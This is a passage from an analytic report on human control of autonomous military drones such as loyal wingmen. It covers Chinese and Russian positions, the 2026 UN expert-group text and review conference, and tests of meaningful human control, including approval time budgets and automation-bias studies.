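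The white paper is far more specific about nuclear weapons. It describes their command as highly centralised, with units following the orders of the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party leads the armed forces. It has no equivalent passage about drones, so the nuclear passage is not evidence that the Commission must approve a wingman's shots.

After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any" military decision, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".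 The second wording is narrower and would probably not cover a single missile fired from a GJ-11, unless it started a war.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In the state news agency Xinhua's report of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, with no mention of weapons. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is therefore good evidence that both leaders want to be seen supporting human control, but weak evidence about any aircraft.

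That same week, the weapons convention's review conference met in Geneva. China was among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). China would give up little by supporting a protocol that adopted its definition.

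### Who expects machines to decide

Chinese officers call the next form of war "intelligentised", meaning that AI will help forces find targets, plan operations and direct weapons, much as computers and networks did in earlier "informatised" warfare. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Whether machines will also make the decisions is a matter of open debate.

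Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a CNAS study based on Chinese-language sources, discusses an article by Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College. Chen expected combat to become too fast for the human brain, so that people would have to give machines most of the power to decide. This is a forecast rather than a recommendation, but it implies that war will eventually make human approval impractical.

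People in the arms industry have gone further. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), also from CNAS, quotes Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms company Norinco, who predicted that future battlefields would have no human fighters and that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025. Allen also describes the Blowfish A2, a small helicopter drone that its maker, Ziyan, advertised as able to carry out precision strikes autonomously.

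Wu Mingxi, a scientist at Norinco, has described three stages of uncrewed warfare. In the first, people lead and machines assist. In the second, machines do most of the fighting under limited control. In the third, machines act on rules that people wrote beforehand. A loyal wingman that takes tasks from a fighter belongs to the first stage, while the bomber order is closer to the third. Even the third stage could count as human control under China's 2022 paper if people could still suspend the machines.

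Other military writing favours keeping decisions with people. *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, argued in a commentary reported by the *South China Morning Post* in early 2025 that AI should remain a tool guided by human decisions, with people planning and AI carrying out the plan. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 64 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the experts writing in them doubted that China had the data, testing or reliable systems that military AI needs.

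| Source | Who decides | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Government white paper, 2025 | People | High as a statement of policy, low on how forces operate |
| Chen, army academy | Increasingly machines | Moderate evidence of debate in the army, none of its orders |
| *PLA Daily* | People | Moderate, since the armed forces run the paper, but a commentary is not an order |
| Zeng and Wu, Norinco | Increasingly machines | Low, since their employer sells weapons |

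The armed forces' own regulations would outweigh all of these. The armed forces began using a new outline for joint operations in November 2020 but have not published its text. Outsiders can therefore follow Chinese officers' debates in print, but they know very little about what a drone unit is allowed to do.

### Two explanations of the gap

China's diplomats promise human control, while some of its officers and engineers expect machines to take over. A common explanation is that China chose a narrow definition to protect its own programmes, and its texts support this. No wingman that anyone is likely to build would meet the five conditions, the 2018 proposal did not cover development, and in 2022 China argued openly that general prohibitions could undermine states' legitimate defence. In a 2023 journal article quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and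 Ingvild Bode call the threshold extremely high. The Chinese delegates they interviewed rejected the description "narrow", though diplomats could be expected to defend their government's paper.

This explanation is less convincing if it applies only to China, because Britain's promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons is about as narrow. Any state with a large weapons industry might prefer a narrow definition.

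The other explanation is that the armed forces are cautious about handing authority to software. They serve the Communist Party rather than the state, and political officers share command with military officers. An organisation built to prevent its own officers from taking unauthorised action would not readily let software do so. The concern about unauthorised actions in the white paper fits this explanation well, as does the J-20S, if its second crew member is there to supervise drones.

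But distrust of subordinates could also make autonomy more attractive. Dennis Blasko, a retired American army officer who studies the Chinese military, has collected its public self-criticism. One slogan, the "five incapables", describes commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. A leadership that believed this might prefer a drone that exactly followed a general's preset order over a captain who had to interpret it. It would then be giving the drone considerable freedom to choose targets and the captain less.

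The two explanations are compatible, because diplomats can keep an option open that commanders do not intend to use. The first is better supported because the definition's omissions are visible in its text, while the argument from party control rests mostly on inference about how the armed forces would behave.

Evidence that China is protecting its programmes would include a procurement document that called for attacks without a communications link, or a trial in which a GJ-11 chose between several targets and fired at one without approval. Evidence of caution would include a regulation that specified the rank of officer who must approve each shot, or an exercise in which armed drones lost contact and returned without firing. Heavy spending on relay aircraft and jam-resistant radios would be weaker evidence of caution, because a force that allowed autonomous attacks would also want good communications.

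In the talks due to finish by 2028, other states could test China's position by proposing to prohibit any weapon that has at least one of three features from China's own definition: nobody can stop it, it attacks indiscriminately, or it evolves beyond human expectations. Outsiders could observe China's response. China's recallable wingmen would still be lawful, so it would give up little by accepting the change if its main concern is losing control. A refusal would suggest that it wants to keep the other 31 combinations of features available.

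## Russia's position on human control of weapons

Russia sees no need for any new prohibition on autonomous weapons, whereas China would prohibit those that have all five features on its list. Russia has argued in papers to the UN expert group and the UN Secretary-General that existing humanitarian law is enough, that people must keep control of autonomous weapons, and that each state should decide how to ensure this.

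Russia's position has barely changed since its *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019). In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia explicitly opposed both a binding agreement and a moratorium on developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. It accepts the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 but doesn't want a common mandatory procedure for doing so. In a 2024 submission, it pointed out that the article doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews.

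### The case for existing law

Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon. If a commander sent a wingman drone to bomb a crowded market, the attack would be unlawful whether a pilot or software released the bomb. But the law doesn't specify how many targets one approval may cover, or how long an approval lasts after jamming cuts the drone's communications link.

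*Taking on the War-Builders* (Acheson, 2023), a disarmament campaigner's report, describes how other states challenged the argument at the expert group's talks in March 2023. Palestine said that existing law doesn't cover matters such as traceability because the people who wrote it never had to deal with autonomous machines. Mexico and Chile said that if no more rules were needed, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose purpose is to restrict particular weapons, would have no justification. This point is awkward for Russia because it considers the convention the best forum for the subject.

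Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can make fewer mistakes than people. In 2024 it called this "common knowledge" but gave no test results. The claim is plausible for some tasks, since software doesn't panic or get tired. But a fault in shared software can cause many drones to make the same mistake, while one pilot's mistake may affect only one aircraft. For example, twenty drones may all attack a new type of airliner if their shared target library misidentifies it as a bomber.

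Russia includes an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the human weaknesses that autonomous weapons could avoid. Zysk (2023) reports in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* that a Russian letter of July 2022 also listed revenge, prejudice and fear. Removing these could prevent some crimes, but a pilot's conscience can also prevent crimes, and software that simply carried out its orders would remove that protection.

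### Eight forms of control

In 2024 Russia listed eight ways for people to control an autonomous weapon. For each one, the table gives a hypothetical example and the closest of Australia's nine stages.

| Russia's form of control | What it could mean for a wingman | Closest Australian stage |
|---|---|---|
| Greater reliability and fault tolerance | A second computer takes over if the first fails | Design and development |
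| Limits on types of target | The drone may attack only bombers | Weapon use parameters |
| Limits on time, area and scale | It has 20 minutes, one zone and two missiles | Weapon use parameters |
| Timely intervention and deactivation | The pilot can cancel an attack | No stage requires this |
| Testing in real operating conditions | Testers jam the link during a trial | Testing, evaluation and review |
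| Trained operators only | The pilot has passed a course on the software | Acceptance, training and certification |
| Control over production | Inspectors check each computer and sensor | Acceptance, training and certification |
| Control over sorting and disposal | Engineers wipe a retired drone's software | None |

Timely intervention is the only one of the eight means of control that requires a person to act during the flight. People could do the rest before take-off or, in the case of disposal, after the drone has left service. Russia wrote that control "can be exercised" by these means but did not say how many a weapon needs, so a state could rely mainly on factory inspections and still claim to have human control.

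Russia's one design requirement is that a weapon's control system should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to change how the weapon operates or to deactivate it partly or completely. Russia has repeated this requirement since 2019, and it is the most demanding part of its position.

### The objection to "meaningful"

Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" because it considers it generally irrelevant to law and likely to politicise the discussion. In 2021 it objected to "form and degree of human involvement" for the same reasons. By 2025, in a submission on military AI, it had also rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which resembles Britain's rule.

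The 2025 list of unwelcome terms also includes "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". This is strange, because Russia puts greater reliability first among its own forms of control. It also argued in 2021 that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, time and area could make it more predictable. The most charitable explanation is that Russia wants reliable and predictable weapons but doesn't want other states to judge them by those terms.

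Zysk's account supports this explanation. She writes that Russia officially considers losing meaningful control of such weapons inadmissible, but argues that "meaningful" would be very difficult to define without politicising the issue. Russia has a point about the definition, since even supporters of the phrase disagree about what it requires. But "timely" intervention is no clearer, as it could mean that the pilot has either two minutes or two seconds to cancel an attack.

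### The 2022 concept

Russia's armed forces have their own policy on AI weapons, a "Concept of Activities" for developing and using them. Zysk dates it to July 2022 and says it appears to be classified. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by the researcher Gerald Mako, describes it as internal guidelines for human accountability.

Part of the concept may be public. *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) mentions a defence ministry document, released in March 2023, that enshrines human control over "many aspects" of military AI. According to UNODA, Russia also submitted a paper to the expert group that year, and the group's first session was in March. The document could be a version of the concept written for foreign readers. The phrase "many aspects" leaves room for exceptions, which could include releasing a weapon.

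The UN papers are clearer about responsibility, which rests with the official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use. This official should know how the weapon works. States, developers and manufacturers are also responsible for their own decisions. If a general ordered an S-70 to destroy any bomber in a zone, a Su-57 pilot took custody of the drone, and its software attacked an airliner, the general would be responsible for using the drone. But Zysk, summarising the 2022 letter, says that responsibility rests with the operator or the "programming", which would point to the pilot or the software's developers instead.

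Russia's UN papers don't require a person to make the final decision on each attack. Defence ministry officials have gone further in public. Bendett reports their view that the final decision always belongs to the human commander. According to the state news agency TASS, Alexander Osadchuk, who led the ministry's innovation directorate, told Russian television in August 2023 that AI would never have the right to use weapons. He was willing to let it identify targets and advise people on decisions.

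If Osadchuk meant that a person must approve every shot, his rule would forbid a wingman from carrying out the general's order by itself. He may have meant only that a person must decide to send the drone, which would still allow this. A television interview is also much weaker evidence of Russia's position than an order to the armed forces.

Bendett reports that some Russian experts expect the human role to shrink to mainly monitoring the battlefield and checking decisions made by robotic systems. He also reports that the ministry's priorities include putting AI into drone control systems and teaming drones with crewed aircraft. Russia has since created a separate force for uncrewed systems but does not appear to have published rules on who may authorise the use of its weapons. TASS reports in *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* that the Kremlin plans wide use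 of AI in its 2027–2036 armaments programme, but the article mentions no limits on what the AI may decide.

### Which wingmen Russia would rule out

Russia wants the expert group to discuss only fully autonomous weapons. In 2019 it defined these as "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out missions "without any involvement of the operator". It opposed discussing drones, because it classed uncrewed aircraft as highly automated rather than autonomous. The S-70 would therefore be outside the category whatever its software did. A year earlier, the Russian defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapon was broader and covered equipment under an operator's remote control.

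The 2024 definition is similar but doesn't repeat the exclusion of drones. A wingman might still fall outside it, because a pilot who gives the drone an order is involved at least at the start. The definition covers very few flying weapons, since the words "other than ordnance" also exclude missiles and probably drones that destroy themselves on their targets, such as Helsing's HX-2.

Even a wingman that met the definition would be legal, because Russia doesn't want to ban the category. Acheson reports that in March 2023 Russia suggested prohibiting only weapons with clear evidence that they could never be used in line with the main principles of humanitarian law. Almost any wingman could pass that test, because it could lawfully attack a warship in an empty stretch of ocean. Two months later the expert group, including Russia, agreed that states must not use weapons that are incapable of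 lawful use (Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*), a rule that also excludes few designs.

The requirement for a means of intervention excludes slightly more, because a drone that nobody could recall or switch off after take-off would fail it. A drone that hunted missile launchers across a populated province for a day would meet the requirement if it had an off switch, though using such a drone there might well be unlawful. A drone that could enlarge its own zone would apparently also meet it, because Russia lists limits on area as a form of control but has no rule against the software changing them. France's proposal, by contrast, would prohibit a weapon that changed its mission framework without human validation.

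The requirement has two further weaknesses. First, the "upper-level control system" might be software, such as a computer aboard a Su-57 that can switch off the drone. Second, the weapon must have a means of intervention, but Russia doesn't state that this means must work at the moment of attack. A jammed wingman could therefore carry on with the order to destroy any bomber. When Russia lost an S-70 over Ukraine in 2024, the accompanying fighter seems to have shot it down because no other way of intervening worked.

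Elsewhere in its 2024 submission, Russia describes a stricter form of control, in which an operator continuously monitors the weapon and can end the mission in an emergency. Russia lists this among measures to reduce risk that "could be effective", but does not make it compulsory. If it did, a wingman would have to stop attacking when it lost its link.

### Compared with Australia and Britain

Russia's forms of control are similar in kind to Australia's and Britain's. All three countries count limits set in advance as human control, and none of their published policies requires a person to approve every shot. Russia demands a means of intervention, which is in one respect stricter than Britain's rule that preset limits can be enough without live supervision.

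Britain sets a minimum of "context-appropriate human involvement", and Australia requires a particular official to choose the control model and be accountable for the system. Russia rejects any international minimum and openly claims the right to choose its own form of control. It is arguably more candid about the discretion it wants than Britain, which keeps a similar freedom by leaving "appropriate" undefined.

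The larger difference is that Russia appears to have had no public inquiry comparable to the scrutiny in Britain and Australia. A House of Lords committee challenged the British policy and received a reply, journalists obtained British targeting slides, and Australian critics gave evidence to parliament. Russia has also restricted scrutiny at the UN. Moyes reports that on the last day of the May 2023 talks, the expert group excluded observer states, international organisations and campaigners at Russia's insistence. If a Russian commander removed a limit on an S-70's targets, outsiders would probably learn of it only from the results of the drone's attacks.

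Russia's use of other drones in Ukraine is limited evidence about its policy on wingmen, because it doesn't establish who would authorise a shot from an S-70. Mako describes small drones that operators steer through fibre-optic cables, which keep a human in control despite jamming, and says that Russian forces have deliberately used them against civilians. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians in 2025. These reports are a good reason to doubt Russia's assurances that it follows humanitarian law, and they show that human control doesn't guarantee lawful attacks. Bode and colleagues (2023) argue that states' use of such weapons shapes norms of human control even without new law, so wartime practice could still influence later rules.

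### Votes in New York and a veto in Geneva

According to the United Nations record, Russia voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and announced votes against four of its paragraphs. In 2024 it voted against the next resolution and, separately, against ten of its paragraphs. Russia had little support, as 152 states voted in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024).

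The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said that the resolution would undermine the expert group in Geneva. This concern has some merit, since parallel talks in New York could draw diplomats and attention away from the group. But the 2025 resolution called on the states in the Geneva talks to finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiating one later (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)).

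The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia very probably voted against it. The UN's library catalogue lists Russia as an additional sponsor, but this looks like a clerical error, since sponsoring the resolution would have been an abrupt reversal. Russia voted against a separate resolution on military AI that year, as did the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (United Nations).

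Russia's conduct at the weapons convention's review conference in November 2026 showed that it objects to more than the forum. The conference began with a dispute over observers' rights, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes to Russia. It ended with Russia refusing to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) had reported that the United States was also likely to oppose negotiations on binding rules.

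The refusal was consistent with Russia's 2021 paper, which had opposed a treaty even within the expert group. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. Russia has a practical reason to prefer Geneva. In the General Assembly, 166 states can pass a resolution over its objection, but the convention works by consensus, so Russia alone can block a decision, including one to make the instrument binding.

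## Whether these arrangements give meaningful human control

Russia objects that "meaningful human control" is too hard to define, but several groups have tried, and their definitions overlap a good deal. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), written by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes for the campaign group Article 36, sets out four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the weapon, the intended result and the surroundings. People should be able to judge, act and intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable.

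The ICRC's position of May 2021 is closer to a set of rules. Under it, states would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that apply force to people. They would limit how long, where and on what scale other autonomous weapons could be used, and might restrict them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places without civilians. A person would supervise each weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

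In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A drone that bombs a launcher after a school bus has parked beside it fails this condition if its commander would have wanted it to stop. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it. Having a person trigger each attack is neither necessary to meet these conditions nor enough to meet either one.

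These criteria reduce to five tests.

| Test | What it requires for a wingman | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Someone knows what the target is and what is near it | Article 36 |
| Time | That person has long enough to decide | Article 36 |
| Predictable behaviour | The drone does what its users expect in those conditions | All three |
| Power to stop | A person can call off the attack | Article 36 and the ICRC |
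| Responsible person | Someone who understood the drone answers for the attack | Article 36 and the tracing condition |

The tests leave out the proposed ban on weapons that target people, which the ICRC (2026) repeated in a working paper for the last round of UN talks. The ICRC's reasons are partly ethical, so more information or time would not remove the objection. A wingman attacking bombers or missile launchers would probably fall outside that ban because its targets are objects, even though there may be people inside them.

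### Four cases

The table applies the tests to four ways of using a wingman.

| Test | Approval from an aircraft | Approval from the ground | A class of targets approved in advance | Attack after the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Good if the crew has its own sensor data | Limited to what the links deliver | Of the class and the zone, not of the target | Out of date |
| Time | Often under a minute in air combat | Similar, but colleagues can help | Possibly hours, before take-off | Only what the approver had earlier |
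| Predictable behaviour | Important | Important | Essential, because software picks the target | Essential |
| Power to stop | Until launch | Until launch, if a longer link holds | While the link works | None |
| Responsible person | The approver, if well informed | The approver, if well informed | The commander who set the limits | Whoever gave the last permission |

Approval by the crew of another aircraft gives the most meaningful human control, mainly because the crew may have its own sensors, as the E-7A's crew did at Woomera. A ground operator who sees only the drone's pictures and labels has nothing to compare them with.

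Dividing the work between two crews, as at Woomera, can weaken control even if everyone does their part well. A person who authorises a shot without knowing how often the other crew's identifications are wrong is formally responsible but may not meet the tracing condition.

When a commander approves a class of targets, nobody knows which one the drone will hit. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) traces the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons to the user setting a general "target profile" without choosing the specific target or knowing exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The commander still knows the class, the zone and the period, which may be enough for an empty stretch of sea but is much less likely to be enough for a province full of lorries.

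An attack after link loss may or may not be under meaningful human control, depending on what the pilot approved. If the pilot approved an attack on one particular jet 20 seconds earlier and the drone has tracked it continuously since, the attack resembles an ordinary missile shot. If the pilot approved attacks on any bomber in the zone, no person has looked at the aircraft the drone attacks and no one can stop the attack. Control then depends almost entirely on the software behaving as people predicted.

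### A budget of fifty seconds

Suppose a drone's software confirms a hostile aircraft 30 kilometres before the last point from which the drone can fire. If they close at 600 metres per second, the controller has:

30,000 / 600 = 50 seconds

If two drones ask for approval at once, the controller has 25 seconds for each. If four ask, the controller has 12.5.

Even these figures overstate the time available, because the controller needs time to switch from one drone to the next. If each switch takes five seconds, 25 seconds falls to 20, and 12.5 falls to 7.5. In 7.5 seconds a pilot can read a label and glance at the track, but probably can't get a second opinion from a radar aircraft.

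Better sensors could provide more time. To give the controller 50 seconds for each of four drones, the software would have to confirm the targets 200 seconds before the last firing point:

200 × 600 = 120,000 metres, or 120 kilometres

Designers could also make the drone treat silence from its controller as a refusal. If the controller runs out of time, the drone does not fire, which is safer for bystanders but may be worse for the crewed aircraft the drone is protecting.

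Controllers usually have more time to decide on ground targets. A drone flying at 240 metres per second takes 125 seconds to cover 30 kilometres towards a parked launcher. It can also turn away and come back if the controller is undecided, unless air defences make a second approach too dangerous.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Extra seconds are of little use if the controller simply agrees with the software. Qazi and colleagues tested this tendency, called automation bias, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got sound advice on every case, while the researchers planted errors in three of the cases for the rest. The doctors who received the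 errors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

Those doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each. The controller with four drones has 12.5 seconds each.

Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) tested a decision closer to approving a missile shot than diagnosing a patient on paper is. Participants saw a rapid series of images labelled as enemies or civilians, then had to recall the label of one image and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

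The participants were not trained operators, and the images disappeared before they had to answer, so they had little evidence with which to resist the robot. A controller with live video might do better, but a pilot looking at a symbol on a map also has little evidence, so the experiment is a reason for concern about that kind of display.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, but this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. That supports training controllers thoroughly, though the Pakistani doctors' results suggest that 20 hours of general instruction is not enough.

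None of these experiments put a pilot in a cockpit with several wingmen, so nobody knows how large the effect would be there. It would probably depend on how often the software had been right before. A controller who has seen 500 correct labels has good reason to trust the next one, which makes a rare error harder to catch.

### Nominal approval and limits set in advance

Critics of live approval can use this evidence to argue that it may be a formality. A July 2024 draft of the UN text covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, and Article 36 welcomed the wording because it closed a loophole. A pilot who accepts whatever the software highlights gives much the same input, even though the drone's makers can truthfully say a human approved the shot.

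Supporters of live approval can reply that even a hurried controller will reject some wrong targets, and that an air force can strengthen this check by giving each controller fewer drones or a second source of data. If approval is too quick to be useful, removing it would still leave the errors in place.

Other governments put more weight on limits that people set before the flight. During the last week of talks in Geneva, Singapore objected to wording that seemed to require people to keep control throughout a weapon's operation, according to a machine transcript of the debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Its delegate gave the example of air defence, as Britain had in 2022. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon may need, as long as people still make the judgements the law requires.

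The ICRC, which wants much stricter rules than Britain does, partly agreed. Its delegate said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. A commander could therefore in principle meet the requirement by choosing the zone, the time and the type of target well.

This is a serious argument for preset limits, but the ICRC attached conditions to it. It wanted the most dangerous weapons ruled out and treated the measures in the draft as a mandatory minimum. Bangladesh warned at the same session that indirect control must not become "merely remote or procedural". A commander who limits a weapon to a large zone without finding out what is inside it has little control over the effects.

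Preset limits work best when commanders have good information about everything in the zone and the permission ends before that information goes out of date. Commanders then have enough time to decide, and may know more than a pilot who has 7.5 seconds. Preset limits work less well than live supervision when something unexpected happens, because a person watching a live picture can notice a problem that nobody covered in the orders.

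### Over the sea and over a town

Defenders of autonomous air combat point out that few civilians live or travel over the open sea. A bomber is also military by nature, whereas a lorry may be a military target only because soldiers are using it that day. The ICRC told the expert group that autonomous weapons pose a much lower risk if they are restricted to targets that are military by nature, because a target that is military only by its use or location may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes.

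Critics can answer that one mistake in the air may kill hundreds of people. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking F-14 fighter. The airliner was climbing along a recognised air route, and the ship's computer system correctly recorded the climb, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

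The case complicates both sides' arguments because it shows that airspace over water can contain civilians and that people can misread a machine's correct output.

A rough calculation helps to compare the risks. Suppose two airliners, each with 180 people aboard, cross a zone at sea while a drone is hunting bombers there. If its software mistakes an airliner for a bomber once in a thousand times, and the drone attacks whenever it makes that mistake, the expected number of civilian deaths is:

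2 × 0.001 × 180 = 0.36

Over land, suppose the drone is hunting launchers among 100 civilian vehicles with two people in each, and mistakes 1% of them:

100 × 0.01 × 2 = 2

The sea is safer in this example. But if the software confused airliners as often as vehicles, the figure at sea would be 3.6, making the sea more dangerous than land. The argument therefore depends on both how few airliners there are and how well the software recognises them. It should recognise them fairly well, because most airliners broadcast their identity and follow known routes, whereas lorries do neither. Jamming could remove some of that information, and an airliner with a failed transponder would be at particular risk.

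Mistakes are more likely in ground attack than in air combat, but the drone can often wait for a human to answer. That favours human approval for each ground strike and preset permission only for some air combat.

### The UN text

The UN expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The foreign minister of the Netherlands, which had chaired the talks, announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report sets out "elements" for a possible agreement, including a description of the weapons covered and a requirement for human judgement.

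EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the description, which covers one or more weapons and technological components operating together that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The United Nations transcript shows that, shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended.

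A wingman that normally waits for approval could therefore count as an autonomous weapon if changing a setting would let it fire without approval. Boeing has not disclosed whether the MQ-28 has such a setting. The StormShroud on its own would presumably fall outside the description because it is unarmed.

The words "operating together" matter for a drone that works with other aircraft. An earlier draft said "integrated combination", which Article 36's *A36 march GGE briefing note* (2025) warned could imply a single physical unit, even though the functions of such a weapon may be spread out. The adopted wording avoids that problem, but EJIL: Talk! argues that it may be too broad. In a network of sensors and weapons, a radar might count as part of an autonomous weapon, and need a legal review, just because it could contribute to an attack. For a wingman, lawyers might have to examine the E-7A's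 radar and the fighter's identification software along with the drone.

### Two words change places

The expert group argued for days about the order of a few words. Its December 2025 draft (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the adopted report refers to "control and human judgement".

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, reports that Pakistan had earlier explained judgement and control separately. *Judgement* means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. *Control* means being able to act on that judgement by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. For example, a pilot who has lost the link to the drone has no control over the attack, even after correctly judging that the target is an airliner.

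Israel supported the new word order because "human judgment and control", as a single phrase, could suggest that people must control the weapon continuously (United Nations). Portugal, Pakistan and other supporters of the old order feared that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean control by a machine. Flight software that kept a wingman inside its zone would then provide the control, and a commander would provide only the judgement. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that people exercised the control.

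The group also removed several safeguards from its June draft. The table lists the main ones 한겨레21 reported, and what each could have meant for a wingman.

| Clause in the June draft | Possible effect on a wingman |
|---|---|
| People can adequately predict, rely on, trace and explain the weapon's operation | The drone keeps a record of why it labelled a contact hostile |
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Commanders cannot send it into a zone whose traffic they do not know |
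| No making, buying, storing or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | A government cannot export such a drone |
| No substantial change to targets or mission limits without a person's approval | The software cannot enlarge its own zone |
| A review after changes that affect target selection or engagement | Lawyers examine new recognition software |
| Limits on the number of engagements | One permission covers two missiles, for example |

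Some of these losses may be smaller than they look. The United States argued that the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects repeated a duty to follow humanitarian law already in the text. The chair removed the clause on manufacture and transfer because some states would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). A version of the clause on mission limits may also have survived, since Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph about functions within authorised "mission parameters" a few hours before adoption.

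The loss of traceability is harder to dismiss. Russia, India and Israel had questioned what traceability and similar terms meant, and a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions. The delegate defined traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. That is a fairly ordinary requirement for an aircraft, and investigators would need such a record after a wrongful attack.

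In January, Human Rights Watch's *statement to ccw gge consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) had objected to an earlier deletion of the same language and asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. After the final session, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the adopted text understated the progress states had made but was enough to start negotiating. Austria also found the result well below its expectations and wanted a mandate to negotiate (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

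### The review conference in November

States could have given that mandate at the weapons convention's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Løvold, who favours a treaty, says a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the outcome.

At about 2 a.m. on the last morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3:30 both were gone, leaving a vaguer mandate to "elaborate" an instrument.

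The September elements are therefore a basis for more talks rather than rules. France had reminded the expert group that the text was not a treaty, and Türkiye put on record that it created no new legal obligations. An air force that ignored the elements would break the law only if it also broke an existing legal duty, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets.

### What the text would require of a wingman

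If states made the September elements binding without changing them, lawyers would first have to decide whether they covered a given wingman. A drone that could not fire without a message from its controller might not be covered, because a person would intervene in every attack. A drone whose software could select and attack targets on its own would be covered, even if the air force always chose to require approval.

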